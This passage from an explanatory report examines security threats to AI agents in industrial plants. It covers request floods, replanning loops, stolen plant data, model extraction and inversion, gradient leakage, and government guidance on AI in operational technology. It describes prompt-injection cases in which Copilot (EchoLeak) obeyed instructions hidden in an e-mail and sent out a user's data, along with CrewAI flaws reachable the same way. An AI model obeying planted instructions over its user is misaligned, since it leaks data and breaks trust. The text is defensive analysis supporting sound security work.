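To see why, let pₙ be the fraction of the time that the server has n requests waiting or in progress. Over a long period, the number rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so l × pₙ = m × pₙ₊₁. Each fraction is therefore l/m times the one before it, which makes the average number of requests l/(m − l). This average also equals l × W, because l requests arrive each second and each stays for an average of W seconds. Setting the two equal gives W = 1/(m − l).

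The table applies this to a server that can handle m = 2 requests a second. In this model, the share of requests that take longer than t seconds is e^(−(m − l)t).

| Requests arriving each second | Average delay | Requests that take over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 5% |
| 1.5 | 2 seconds | 22% |
| 1.9 | 10 seconds | 74% |
| 1.99 | 100 seconds | 97% |

If the plant's own agents send one request a second, an attacker can raise the average delay from 1 second to 10 seconds by sending another 0.9 requests a second, or 54 a minute. A loose rate limit might allow that many.

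Retries can make the delay far worse. Suppose the agents give up after three seconds and ask again, but the server still processes the abandoned requests. At 1.9 requests a second, the agents would resend 74% of their requests. The server couldn't handle the extra load, so the queue would keep growing.

The delay can also outlast the flood. At three requests a second, the backlog grows by one request every second, so a ten-minute flood leaves 600 waiting. The server then needs another ten minutes to clear them while it handles normal traffic.

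Whether a ten-second delay matters depends on the task. A PLC that repeats its program every 10 milliseconds completes 1,000 cycles in that time, so it should not have to wait for the server. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt noted that most scheduling and transport tasks need an answer within milliseconds to seconds. A vehicle that has to ask before entering a shared aisle would stand idle for ten seconds at every crossing. The KTH agent decides every 30 seconds, so it would lose a third of the time between decisions. The oven's agent would hardly be affected because it changes its target only a few times a day.

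A late answer can also be wrong. If the aisle was clear when the vehicle sent its request but another vehicle has since entered, the permission is as misleading as a replayed sensor reading, so the loss of availability leads to a loss of integrity. The server should therefore discard any request whose deadline has passed, which also shortens the queue. Separate limits for each sender and a reserved queue for urgent requests would also help.

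The same arithmetic applies to a message broker. A broker usually handles far more messages a second than an AI model can, but overloading it slows every connected agent. Giving each production line its own broker would keep a flood on one line from delaying the others.

### Endless replanning, quotas and lost connections

An agent can also be busy without accomplishing anything. Suppose a scheduling agent needs 30 seconds to make a plan and starts again whenever a machine's status changes. An attacker can keep it from ever finishing by reporting every 20 seconds that a machine has broken down or been repaired, alternating between the two. The false reports compromise integrity first, which then makes the schedule unavailable. Letting the agent finish each plan before it considers new reports would prevent this, and its schedule would always be based on information no more than about a minute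 old. A separate stop signal would still have to take effect immediately.

Agents that use a paid cloud model can run out of quota. Suppose the oven's agent makes one request a minute and its contract allows 5,000 a day. Someone who has stolen its login and sends one request a second would use up the allowance in under an hour and a half, leaving the agent without a model for the rest of the day. In this case, a breach of confidentiality leads to a loss of availability. A planted instruction that makes the agent check everything repeatedly could have a similar effect without a stolen login.

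Without a cap, the attack runs up the model bill instead of stopping the agent. The final development stage of Forescout's experiment, before the PLC was lost, cost $535.74 in model use over about eight and a half hours. An agent stuck in a loop at that rate would cost roughly $1,500 a day. If production depends on the agent, it may be cheaper to let the bill grow and alert someone than to cut off the model. Each agent should at least have its own quota, so that an office chatbot can't use up the quota of an agent on the production line.

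A remote model is also only as available as the connection to it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models the threats to a robot that takes its orders from a nearby server, which consults an LLM in the cloud. The study did not carry out any attacks. In this design, an attacker can cut the cloud connection, so that the server gets no new plans, or the wireless link to the robot, so that the robot cannot receive existing plans.

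Their method uses STRIDE, the threat checklist applied earlier to the simulated factory. The standard version lists denial of service as a threat to programs, stored data and connections, but not to outside parties such as the company that runs the model. Engineers who followed it mechanically would prepare for a cut cable but might overlook an outage at the provider, which would also stop the robot from receiving plans.

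### What a stopped factory costs

At the end of August 2025, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems to contain a cyberattack. Production stopped for about five weeks and then restarted in stages. The incident shows how expensive a stoppage can become, although it is not known to have involved an AI agent.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, including suppliers and dealers. The Office for National Statistics initially reported that British motor vehicle production fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off the country's monthly output.

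The carmaker's five-week stoppage was an extreme case, and most wrong reboots would last minutes. But its decision to shut down resembled the KTH agent's option of resetting everything, which carries a penalty of 12 in the model, barely more than the penalty for leaving one tank corrupted for 30 seconds. Restarting took the carmaker far longer than shutting down, and much of the cost fell on other companies. If a plant based its agent's penalties only on its own lost output, the agent would stop production too readily.

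### Running without the agent

A plant that loses an agent can keep producing if its PLCs still work, because they can hold the last target or return to a preset one. A timer in the PLC can make the switch automatically when the agent has sent nothing for too long. An attacker who cuts off the agent then deprives the plant of, at most, the agent's improvement over ordinary control. For example, if the conventional controls can take over at the Fadhili gas plant, losing Yokogawa's agents should increase steam, amine and power use by roughly the amount the agents save.

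If the curing oven's agent is unavailable, holding the last target temperature may overheat thin brackets, and returning to 180 °C may leave thick ones soft. With a short table of bracket types and temperatures beside the oven, an operator could choose the right target without any AI.

Ordinary control helps less when many decisions depend on each other. A person can set one oven by hand but probably can't direct 50 vehicles around a warehouse, so the warehouse might instead use fixed routes and fewer vehicles. Ordinary control also fails if it relies on the same damaged systems as the agent. For example, falsified temperatures in the historian would mislead an operator just as they misled the agent.

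When an attack disables the central control system as well, operators have to run the process by hand. In 2026, the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 industrial practitioners whether their critical operations could run safely this way for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

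Executives were more confident. In a separate survey, all the executives who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. The comparison is imperfect because the practitioners were asked about losing central control of the plant itself. Hinton adds in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (2026) that SANS does not say how many executives responded and that seven vendors sponsored the research, several of which sell monitoring tools. The answers are also self-assessments.

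Even 48 hours would often be too short. Hinton reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. In addition, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. This dependence on a few people could get worse as agents take over routine decisions, because operators would get less practice at making them.

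Backups solve only part of the problem. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), the previous year's survey of 330 professionals, found that 66% had backup, recovery or failover procedures for OT, but only about a third tested or simulated a recovery. The 2026 results suggest that testing may help. Among organisations that tested their plans annually and fully included control systems in their continuity planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are expectations, not measured recovery times, and organisations that test may simply be better run.

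A plant can test its fallback by switching the agent off, first for an hour and later for a whole shift, with the usual operators in charge. The test should include switching the agent back on. It will have missed part of the process's history, so it should only make recommendations until an operator has confirmed that they fit the plant's current state. The safety interlocks must stay on throughout, because a crew in a hurry to restart may be tempted to bypass them. CISA and its partner agencies list bypassed safety processes among the risks of using AI in OT.

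## Theft of plant data and of the agents' credentials

Intruders can disable safety logic more easily if they have read it first. In 2026, intruders copied control programs from PLCs in the American water, energy and local government sectors, then changed some of the programs so that critical shutdowns and alarms no longer worked. The FBI, CISA and five other US government bodies describe the campaign in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), advisory AA26-097A, which they updated in July. They do not mention AI agents at any of the victims. But the campaign shows how intruders can use stolen plant data to prepare an attack, and an agent usually has access to a lot of plant data.

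### Copied programs and altered safety logic

The PLCs were misconfigured and open to the internet. The intruders rented servers and used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to PLCs made by Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. They then copied project files, which contain a PLC's ladder logic and settings.

After these thefts, the FBI and CISA found that the intruders had modified or deleted parts of the logic and manipulated the data on operators' displays. The changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could enter an unsafe condition without notifying anyone. The agencies do not say whether the altered displays looked normal.

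At one site, the intruders loaded a project file that kept the logic for downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, attackers compromised at least 75 devices and replaced the valid ladder logic with their own. Operators are likely to notice when a whole program disappears, but less likely to notice when a program keeps working without its safety limits. An attacker needs the original program to write such a version, which is probably why the intruders copied the files first, although the FBI and its partners do not say so.

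Confidentiality therefore failed first, followed by the integrity of the programs and displays. In a few cases the victims also suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

The agencies attribute the current campaign to an unnamed Iranian-affiliated group. In *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes a campaign in the US and the UK to CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026), the group expanded its tools between February 2025 and August 2026 to target equipment from several manufacturers rather than one. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) describes a shift from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging those used for safety.

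The agencies' first recommendation is to disconnect PLCs from the public internet and route any remote access through a secure gateway. Some PLCs also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes when set to "run". An engineer should check the program before turning the switch, because the switch locks in whatever is loaded, including an intruder's version. Backups need the same check. The switch protects the program's integrity, but an intruder may still be able to copy the program.

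### A group that collects alarm data

Some intruders have taken plant data without altering anything. *AZURITE*, a profile by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a group active since 2021 that breaks in through firewalls and remote-access gateways. The group then moves to the workstations engineers use to program PLCs and copies alarm data, PLC configurations, data from operators' screens and process information. SecurityWeek reports that it also takes network diagrams. The victims include manufacturers, carmakers, energy companies and government bodies in the United States, Europe, Australia and East Asia.

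An attacker can use stolen alarm data to learn how far a process can stray before anyone notices. Suppose an attacker wants to run the curing oven 10 degrees too hot. If the attacker knows only that the alarm threshold is a whole number of degrees from 5 to 20 above the target, with each equally likely, the chance of setting off the alarm is 6 in 16, or about 38%. An attacker who has copied the threshold knows in advance whether the alarm will go off. In the ConfGuard tests, adaptive attackers used the same kind of knowledge to stay just inside each defence's limit.

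Dragos advises companies to treat any AZURITE intrusion as preparation for a destructive attack, an inference from the kind of data stolen. Cyber Daily reports that the group is not believed capable of attacking control systems directly and that Dragos has not seen it manipulate them. SecurityWeek notes that the aim may be to steal intellectual property. Dragos sells industrial monitoring, so it has some commercial interest in the more alarming interpretation. But a victim can't tell from the theft which interpretation is right, and the thief can sell or reuse the data later.

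In February 2026, Dragos added AZURITE and two other groups to its list of groups that threaten industrial systems. The company was then tracking 26 such groups, 11 of which had been active in 2025.

### One agent with many keys

AZURITE has to find the right workstation, work out what is on it and collect the useful files. An agent already does much of this work in its normal job. The curing oven's agent reads the historian, the day's orders and the shift notes to choose a temperature. A maintenance agent may also read drawings, manuals, recipes and e-mail, and it needs a login or digital key for each system. An intruder who takes over the agent can use all of these logins and keys, and can ask the agent in plain language where the recipes are.

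The use of a stolen key is also hard to distinguish from an agent's normal activity. An engineer who opens 500 drawings at three in the morning looks suspicious, but an agent may do this every night. The volume of data gives little warning either. If each reading takes four bytes, two weeks of readings from four sensors, taken once a second, come to less than 20 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. The oven's recipe is even smaller, since it consists only of a temperature and a time.

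Short-lived keys reduce the risk. Suppose the oven's agent makes four decisions a day and each time receives a key that expires after five minutes. The keys are then valid for 20 minutes a day instead of 1,440, so a copied key is useless more than 98% of the time. This doesn't help if the intruder controls the agent's server and can request new keys, but limiting what each key can open still does. The oven's agent needs only the temperatures of one oven, so it doesn't need a key to the whole historian.

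### EchoLeak and the way out

An attacker may not need to steal a key if a planted instruction can make the agent send the data. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's e-mail and company files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how a single crafted e-mail could make Copilot disclose sensitive data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. When Copilot later used the e-mail as background for a task, it followed the instructions hidden there, and the data went out in an automatic web request.

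The security company Aim Labs discovered the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it by the time it became public in June. Reddy and Gujral found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack, so EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, not that it caused any harm. EchoLeak got past several defences, including Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.

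In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) considers EchoLeak another case of the "lethal trifecta". Unlike the attacker who started the pump, a thief needs a way to send data out, so blocking that route is a much better defence against theft than against the pump attack.

An attacker might write to a plant's AI agent from a supplier's hacked e-mail account and ask for a curing recipe. The attack fails if the agent that reads suppliers' e-mail can't open recipes, whatever the model does. If one agent must both read the e-mail and open recipes, the plant can restrict where that agent sends data. A list of approved destinations works only if none of them will forward the data to anyone else, and the restriction has to cover images and links as well as messages.

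The data theft in EchoLeak began with an integrity failure, in which Copilot gave an outsider's text the same authority as its user's instructions. In the PLC campaign, the theft came first and the false instructions followed.

### Flaws in the software that runs agents

Agents also run on ordinary software with ordinary bugs. LangFlow and CrewAI, the two frameworks in the simulated factory, have both had serious ones.

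Attackers have exploited LangFlow repeatedly. In May 2025, CISA added a LangFlow flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks (Security Affairs, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). CISA added a second, CVE-2026-33017, in 2026 and gave federal agencies until 8 April to fix it. This flaw affected versions before 1.9.0, and attackers could exploit it without logging in (NVD, *CVE-2026-33017*). According to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*, attacks began within 20 hours of the flaw's disclosure.

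Two more Langflow flaws followed. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) reports that CISA listed CVE-2026-55255 as actively exploited in July. The other, CVE-2026-9198, let an outsider run any code on a default installation without logging in. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 and describes it as reportedly under active attack. It affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, so a plant that had installed version 1.9.0 to fix the earlier flaw was still exposed.

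An attacker who can run code on an agent's server can generally read whatever the agent can read, including its keys. The attacker doesn't have to fool the model, so resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent this theft. None of these sources identifies a factory among the victims.

The comparable flaws in CrewAI did depend on fooling the model. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes four that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection if the agent had a tool for running code. The attacker could then read files on the server, contact internal services, steal credentials and run their own code. The center reports no attacks that used these flaws.

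Its advisory from March 2026 warned that no complete fix was available, but CrewAI stated in May that current releases fix all four. The company removed the code-running tool and added checks on which files and addresses the other tools may open. Users can switch off at least some of these checks, so a plant should confirm that they are still on in its installation.

Twenty hours is very little time for a factory, where engineers often wait for a planned stoppage to install updates. They can usually update the agents' software on a faster schedule than the PLCs', provided the plant can run without the agents for an hour. Keeping the agents' server off the internet would also have protected it from most outsiders in the LangFlow attacks.

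### Copying a model by asking it questions

A thief may want the model as well as the data. A thief who cannot get the model file may still be able to build a copy from the model's answers, which is called model extraction.

Suppose the oven's temperature comes from a simple model:

temperature = a + b × thickness + c × arrival temperature

An attacker who can query the model but can't see a, b or c can recover the whole model by querying it about three brackets. For a thickness of 2 mm and an arrival temperature of 20 °C, the model outputs 180 °C. For 4 mm and 20 °C, it outputs 190 °C, so b is 5 degrees per millimetre. For 2 mm and 30 °C, it outputs 178 °C, so c is −0.2. Substituting b and c into the first result gives a = 174. A model of this form with n inputs takes n + 1 queries to recover.

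Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied similar methods to commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a model, hosted by Amazon, that recognised handwritten digits. The model was simple and was not an industrial one. Copying a large neural network takes many more queries, and the copy is usually only approximate.

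Rate limits slow extraction. At one query a minute, 650 queries would take nearly 11 hours, and an unusual run of queries might attract attention. But an intruder who can watch the agent's normal traffic doesn't need to send any queries, since each request and answer provides another example.

An approximate copy of a detector is often good enough for testing an attack in advance. The researchers who poisoned water-treatment detectors assumed that the attacker knew the detector in full. A thief with a copy can test false readings against it privately and send the plant only those that pass, so the loss of confidentiality makes an attack on integrity easier.

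### Recovering data from a model

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to recover information about its training data. The attacker searches for inputs that the model scores as typical or ideal. For example, if a model predicts how likely a bracket is to pass inspection, the temperature and time with the highest score are probably close to the secret recipe.

An anomaly detector can disclose the same thing. Suppose a detector scores an oven temperature x by its squared distance from the normal temperature m:

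score = (x − m)²

The attacker submits 170 °C and receives a score of 400, then submits 180 °C and receives 100. Subtracting one score from the other gives

(170 − m)² − (180 − m)² = 20m − 3,500 = 300

so m is 190 °C. If the detector had reported only "normal" or "alarm", the attacker would have had to search for the edges of the normal range. This is slower and may set off alarms. A detector should therefore keep its exact scores from programs that don't need them, although engineers still need the scores to adjust its threshold.

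The models in these examples are easy to invert because they are simple. Inverting a detector with dozens of sensors usually gives a rough picture of normal operation rather than the readings from a particular day. Even a rough picture may reveal a recipe, since recipes are often just a few steady values.

### Why training data outlive deletion

When a contract ends, a manufacturer may delete the customer's process readings from the historian. Deleting them does not change any model trained on those readings, because training has already used them to set the model's internal numbers. Copies of the readings may also remain in backups and on a supplier's server.

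Some types of model keep more of their training data than others. The nearest-neighbour detector in the tests of contaminated training data compares each new reading with old ones, so its saved file normally contains the old readings. A one-class SVM keeps only the readings on or outside its boundary. PCA keeps only averages and patterns of variation, but the average oven temperature may be the number the customer wanted to protect. An autoencoder stores no list of readings, but engineers usually save each sensor's scale with it, which may include the highest and lowest values recorded.

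LLMs can memorise training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found that 604 of the 1,800 GPT-2 passages they examined had been memorised from its training data. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, so the experiment doesn't show how often a factory's model would reveal a recipe. But repetition makes memorisation more likely, and a company that fine-tunes a model on a small set of procedures may train it on the same text many times.

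Retraining a model without the deleted data is the dependable way to remove that data's influence. "Machine unlearning" methods try to do this with less computation, but it is hard to check that nothing remains. The plant also has to find every older version of the model. Comparing a detector with one from a year earlier can reveal slow poisoning, but keeping the older version also preserves whatever it learned from the deleted data. A manufacturer that expects to delete a customer's readings should probably train a separate model for that customer, so that it can delete the whole model.

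### Federated learning

Federated learning is meant to let several plants train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, an oven manufacturer could send the current model to each customer's factory, which would train it on local readings and return only the changes to the model. A central server would then average the changes and send out a new version.

The changes can themselves reveal the readings. Take a model that predicts a coating's hardness from the oven temperature x as wx + b. If a factory trains it on one reading by the usual method of reducing the squared error, the gradients that it sends back are proportional to

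for w: error × x

for b: error

Dividing the first by the second gives x. If a factory sends −760 and −4, the temperature was 190 °C. The server knows w and b, so it can work out the hardness too.

Training on many readings at once mixes them together, but this gives less protection when the process is steady. If the oven stayed at 190 °C throughout, the ratio is still 190 unless the errors cancel out. Recovering data from larger models is harder, but Zhu, Liu and Han recovered images from a neural network's gradients in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019).

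With secure aggregation, the server can read only the combined changes from all the factories. This hides each factory's changes well when 50 take part, but if there are only two, each can subtract its own changes from the total to find the other's. Adding random noise to the changes gives further protection but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The shared model can also leak information through its outputs after training ends, so federated learning does not guarantee secrecy.

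### What confidential computing protects

Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit, but a program has to decrypt the data to use them. Confidential computing protects data during use. The processor encrypts the program's memory and holds the key, so the server's operating system and administrators can't read the contents. In a process called attestation, the processor can also send a signed statement of which program it has loaded, and a customer can check this statement before sending any data.

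Confidential computing would suit the oven's agent, which sends recipes and order volumes to a model on a supplier's server. The supplier's staff could run the model without being able to read the requests, and an intruder who controlled the server's operating system would be unable to read them either. It could also protect a manufacturer's own model on a computer at a customer's site.

Confidential computing would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot had permission to read the data and sent it out itself. It does not prevent model extraction either, since the attacker uses the model's normal answers. A flaw like those in LangFlow could let an attacker's code run inside the protected area if the vulnerable program runs there. Attestation confirms which program is running, but not that the program is free of bugs or that its input is true. The server's owner can still switch it off,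 so confidential computing does not improve availability.

Hardware protection also has limits. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack required physical access to the server, which is much easier to get if the computer is in an unlocked cabinet on a factory floor than if it is in a guarded data centre.

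### Whether secrecy still protects a plant

An attacker who knows nothing about a plant has to learn which tag controls which pump, how the process reacts and what sets off an alarm. Attackers on the Tennessee Eastman simulation needed thousands of trials to learn this. That difficulty protects real plants too, but every theft reduces it. Much of the general knowledge was never secret, since manuals are often public and the intruders in the PLC campaign used the manufacturers' own software.

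Standard equipment also helps attackers, because they can use what they learn about one model of controller at every site that has it. They can reuse less of what they learn about a custom chemical process. The Hacker News links CyberAv3ngers to attacks in October 2026 on refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets, which forced units into continuous heating and defrost cycles to spoil the food.

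AI could reduce the protection further by reading stolen drawings and PLC programs faster than a person can. There is little public evidence from real attacks. During a wider intrusion at a Mexican water utility, which Dragos examined, an AI model identified an industrial gateway without being asked to look for one. Such a gateway connects office systems to OT, so it is a natural next target, but the attackers did not breach the OT. The case shows that a model can recognise industrial equipment that an attacker without industrial experience might overlook, but not that it could have operated the equipment or understood the process behind it.

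Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* reports US agencies' claim that attackers targeting these controllers use AI tools to write exploitation scripts. Writing a script is a different task from learning how a particular plant works. The July text of AA26-097A doesn't mention AI, and the methods it describes would have worked without AI.

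Secrecy is therefore still useful, mainly because it slows attackers down and forces them to make mistakes that defenders can see. It is a poor last line of defence because a plant can't replace most of its secrets after a theft.

| What the intruder copies | What it makes easier | What the plant can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's login | Reading data or sending commands as the agent | Cancel it and issue another within minutes |
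| Alarm thresholds | Staying just below them | Change some, within the limits of the process |
| A PLC program | Altering safety logic while the process keeps running | Compare the running program with a trusted copy |
| A trained detector | Rehearsing an attack in private | Retrain it, or add a detector of a different kind |
| A recipe or plant layout | Copying the product, or planning damage | Very little |

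The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Plants can test their defences on the same assumption by giving testers the drawings, the thresholds and a copy of the detector. Giving them this information can change which defence looks best, as it did in the ConfGuard tests once the attacker knew the thresholds.

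Engineers can also make theft easier to detect by placing a false login among the agent's real ones and setting an alarm for any attempt to use it. The agent never needs that login, so a single attempt is good evidence that someone has copied the real ones too.

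## The 2025 joint government guidance on AI in operational technology

Researchers developed most of the defences in the earlier cases against particular attacks, but plant operators have to choose defences before they know which attack will come, preferably before they buy the agent. On 3 December 2025, CISA and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published joint guidance to help with that choice. They wrote it for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, but most of it applies equally to factories.

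### The four principles

The agencies organise their advice under four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

Understanding AI depends mostly on training. Staff who rely on an AI system can lose the skill to run the process without it. The agencies want staff to practise checking the system's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

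Under the guidance, considering the use of AI includes asking whether an established technology would do the job. NSA (2025), another of the US agencies involved, summarises the advice as adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. By this test the curing oven may not need an LLM, since a short table of bracket types and temperatures would probably provide most of the benefit. In an invented business case in the guidance, an owner wants a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The owner also requires that false alarms be rare and that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. Targets like these give an owner grounds for removing a system that misses them.

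Governance means deciding who is responsible for the data, the model and the results. Testing starts on dedicated test equipment, moves to a more realistic system that includes real hardware, and reaches production last.

For oversight, the agencies recommend an inventory of every AI component and everything that depends on it, with a log of inputs and outputs. The log should record the AI system under its own identity, because if an assistant starts a pump using an engineer's login, an ordinary log will show that the engineer started it.

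### Sending data out of the plant

An AI system outside the plant network can log in and fetch readings, or a program inside the plant can send it selected readings. The agencies prefer the second arrangement, which they call push-based, because it gives the AI system no lasting access to the plant that an intruder could take over.

The strength of this protection depends on the equipment. A firewall can block connections that start outside the plant, but an ordinary connection from inside still carries replies. An intruder who controls the receiving server might use those replies to attack the program that sends the data. A data diode physically removes the return path, for instance by using an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. The receiver can't confirm that a message has arrived, so the sender may number its messages to let the receiver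 detect missing ones.

Pushing data out protects the plant's integrity and availability, since an intruder on the AI server can't send commands back. It protects confidentiality less. CISA warns that a central store of plant data can help an attacker plan more targeted damage, and advises sending only the readings or summaries the AI system needs. A diode also lets false readings through, so it wouldn't have protected the maintenance agent.

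A one-way link also cannot carry the agent's decisions back. That is fine for an agent that only recommends repairs, but the curing oven's agent would need a person to type in each temperature, or a separate channel that accepts only a temperature.

### Human approval and the fallback

The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. Recommendations can go through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. For active AI, the agencies advise limiting what it can control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also cite latency. A person usually takes longer to decide than an LLM, so the agencies probably mean that a system too slow for a control task shouldn't be doing it.

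A person who supervises an agent without approving each action can help only if there is time to intervene. If a process is m units from its limit and approaches it at r units per minute, the supervisor has

m/r minutes

to notice the problem, understand it and act. An oven 20 degrees below its limit that warms by 2 degrees a minute allows ten minutes. A vessel 5 bar below its pressure limit that gains 1 bar a second allows five seconds. A person would have to approve the agent's action beforehand, or a fixed rule in the controller would have to stop it.

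Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest involving a person when a value crosses a safety threshold, another sensor gives a conflicting reading or the process changes state. This takes less attention than approving every change, but an attacker who knows the threshold can keep values just within it. Human approval mainly protects integrity and somewhat reduces availability.

To protect availability, the plant needs a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control, and the agencies want the plant to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger it. For example, the oven's PLC might stop using the agent's targets after three rejected batches and take them from the table instead. An attacker could then switch the agent off by making it perform badly, but the factory would lose only the agent's savings.

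### What to ask of suppliers

Some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to ask where the model runs, whether the supplier will train on their data, and whether the product can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud. Suppliers should also tell customers when they discover that the AI can give improper advice.

Buyers should also request a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product and their versions. An SBOM is most useful when somebody discloses a flaw in a component, because attackers may start exploiting it within a day, as they did with LangFlow. A plant with SBOMs could search them in minutes for products containing an affected version, instead of e-mailing its suppliers, which might take more than a day. Depending on the flaw, an SBOM can help protect availability, integrity or confidentiality.

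But an SBOM does not describe how its components behave, so the PLC-writing model with a planted backdoor would look like any other entry. A supplier can also replace a model on its own server without changing any software in the plant, so the list can stay accurate while the agent starts making different decisions. The agencies' separate request for information about the model's origin and hosting may therefore matter more for agents.

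The agencies also want operators to control when AI features are on. If researchers find a serious flaw in a controller's built-in assistant, a plant that can disable the assistant can keep the controller running while it waits for a fix. This option protects availability, and also confidentiality if the assistant sends data to the supplier. A buyer should test the device with the AI off before signing the contract, because other functions may depend on the AI.

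### LLMs and safety decisions

CISA and its partners state that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they are unreliable. An LLM can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer, even with no attacker present.

Since "safety" here means only physical safety, the curing oven's agent can still choose a target within the PLC's range, as long as the separate interlock stays in place. The agent should not influence when the interlock acts or whether anyone may bypass it.

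Testing an LLM well enough for the interlock's job would be difficult. Safety engineers rate a protective function partly by how often it fails when the plant needs it. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a function that rarely has to act must fail in fewer than one case in 1,000 to reach safety integrity level 3, the second highest. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row would be 0.999^n. That falls to 5% at

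n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the claim with 95% confidence. A simulator could run that many, but the tests would have to resemble real emergencies, and the plant would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model. The tests would still provide little evidence about inputs that an attacker had designed to cause a failure.

The words "almost certainly" leave room for exceptions, but the agencies don't specify what evidence would justify one. Safety decisions can also be hard to separate from maintenance decisions, because a part whose repair is postponed may later injure someone.

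### Where the measures conflict

| Measure | What it mainly protects | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push data out | Integrity and availability of the plant | More copies of the data; no route back for decisions |
| Human approval | Integrity | Delay and staff time |
| Fallback to ordinary control | Availability | Lower efficiency while in use; time for practice |
| SBOM | Whichever property a known flaw threatens | A useful list for an attacker who steals it |
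| Disabling AI features | Availability and confidentiality | Functions that depend on the AI |

Human approval depends on operators taking warnings seriously, and CISA notes that false alarms distract them and can cause needless downtime. It advises comparing the number of false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, ten of them dangerous. A checker that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 109 alarms, and only about 8% of them will be justified. Operators who reject every flagged decision will mostly reject good ones, and they may soon stop rejecting any.

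The agencies favour products that work without constant internet access, but they also want regular updates to models and software, which are harder to deliver to an isolated system. A staging server between the office and plant networks is a reasonable compromise. The server downloads each update, and staff check the file before sending it to the plant network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends such a server for updates to security software. The check delays updates, but an isolated agent is harder for an outsider to reach in the meantime.

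The advice on learning is less consistent. The agencies recommend continuously refining models with new plant data to reduce errors. They also list data poisoning as a threat, but do not discuss how the two conflict. Retraining in approved batches would largely meet the recommendation and address the threat.

A complete log of the oven agent's inputs and outputs helps investigators after an attack, but it also contains the curing recipe. The plant therefore has to protect the log as carefully as it protects the historian.

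### Zones and conduits

The agencies tell owners to fit AI into their existing security frameworks. The leading framework in industry is IEC 62443, an international series of standards. It groups equipment with the same security requirements into zones, whereas the Purdue model sorts equipment by its job. The zones are connected by controlled channels called conduits.

Engineers assess the risk to each zone and set a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 assumes a sophisticated attacker who knows industrial systems, and level 4 assumes one who also has extensive resources. The engineers then choose equipment and controls that meet the target.

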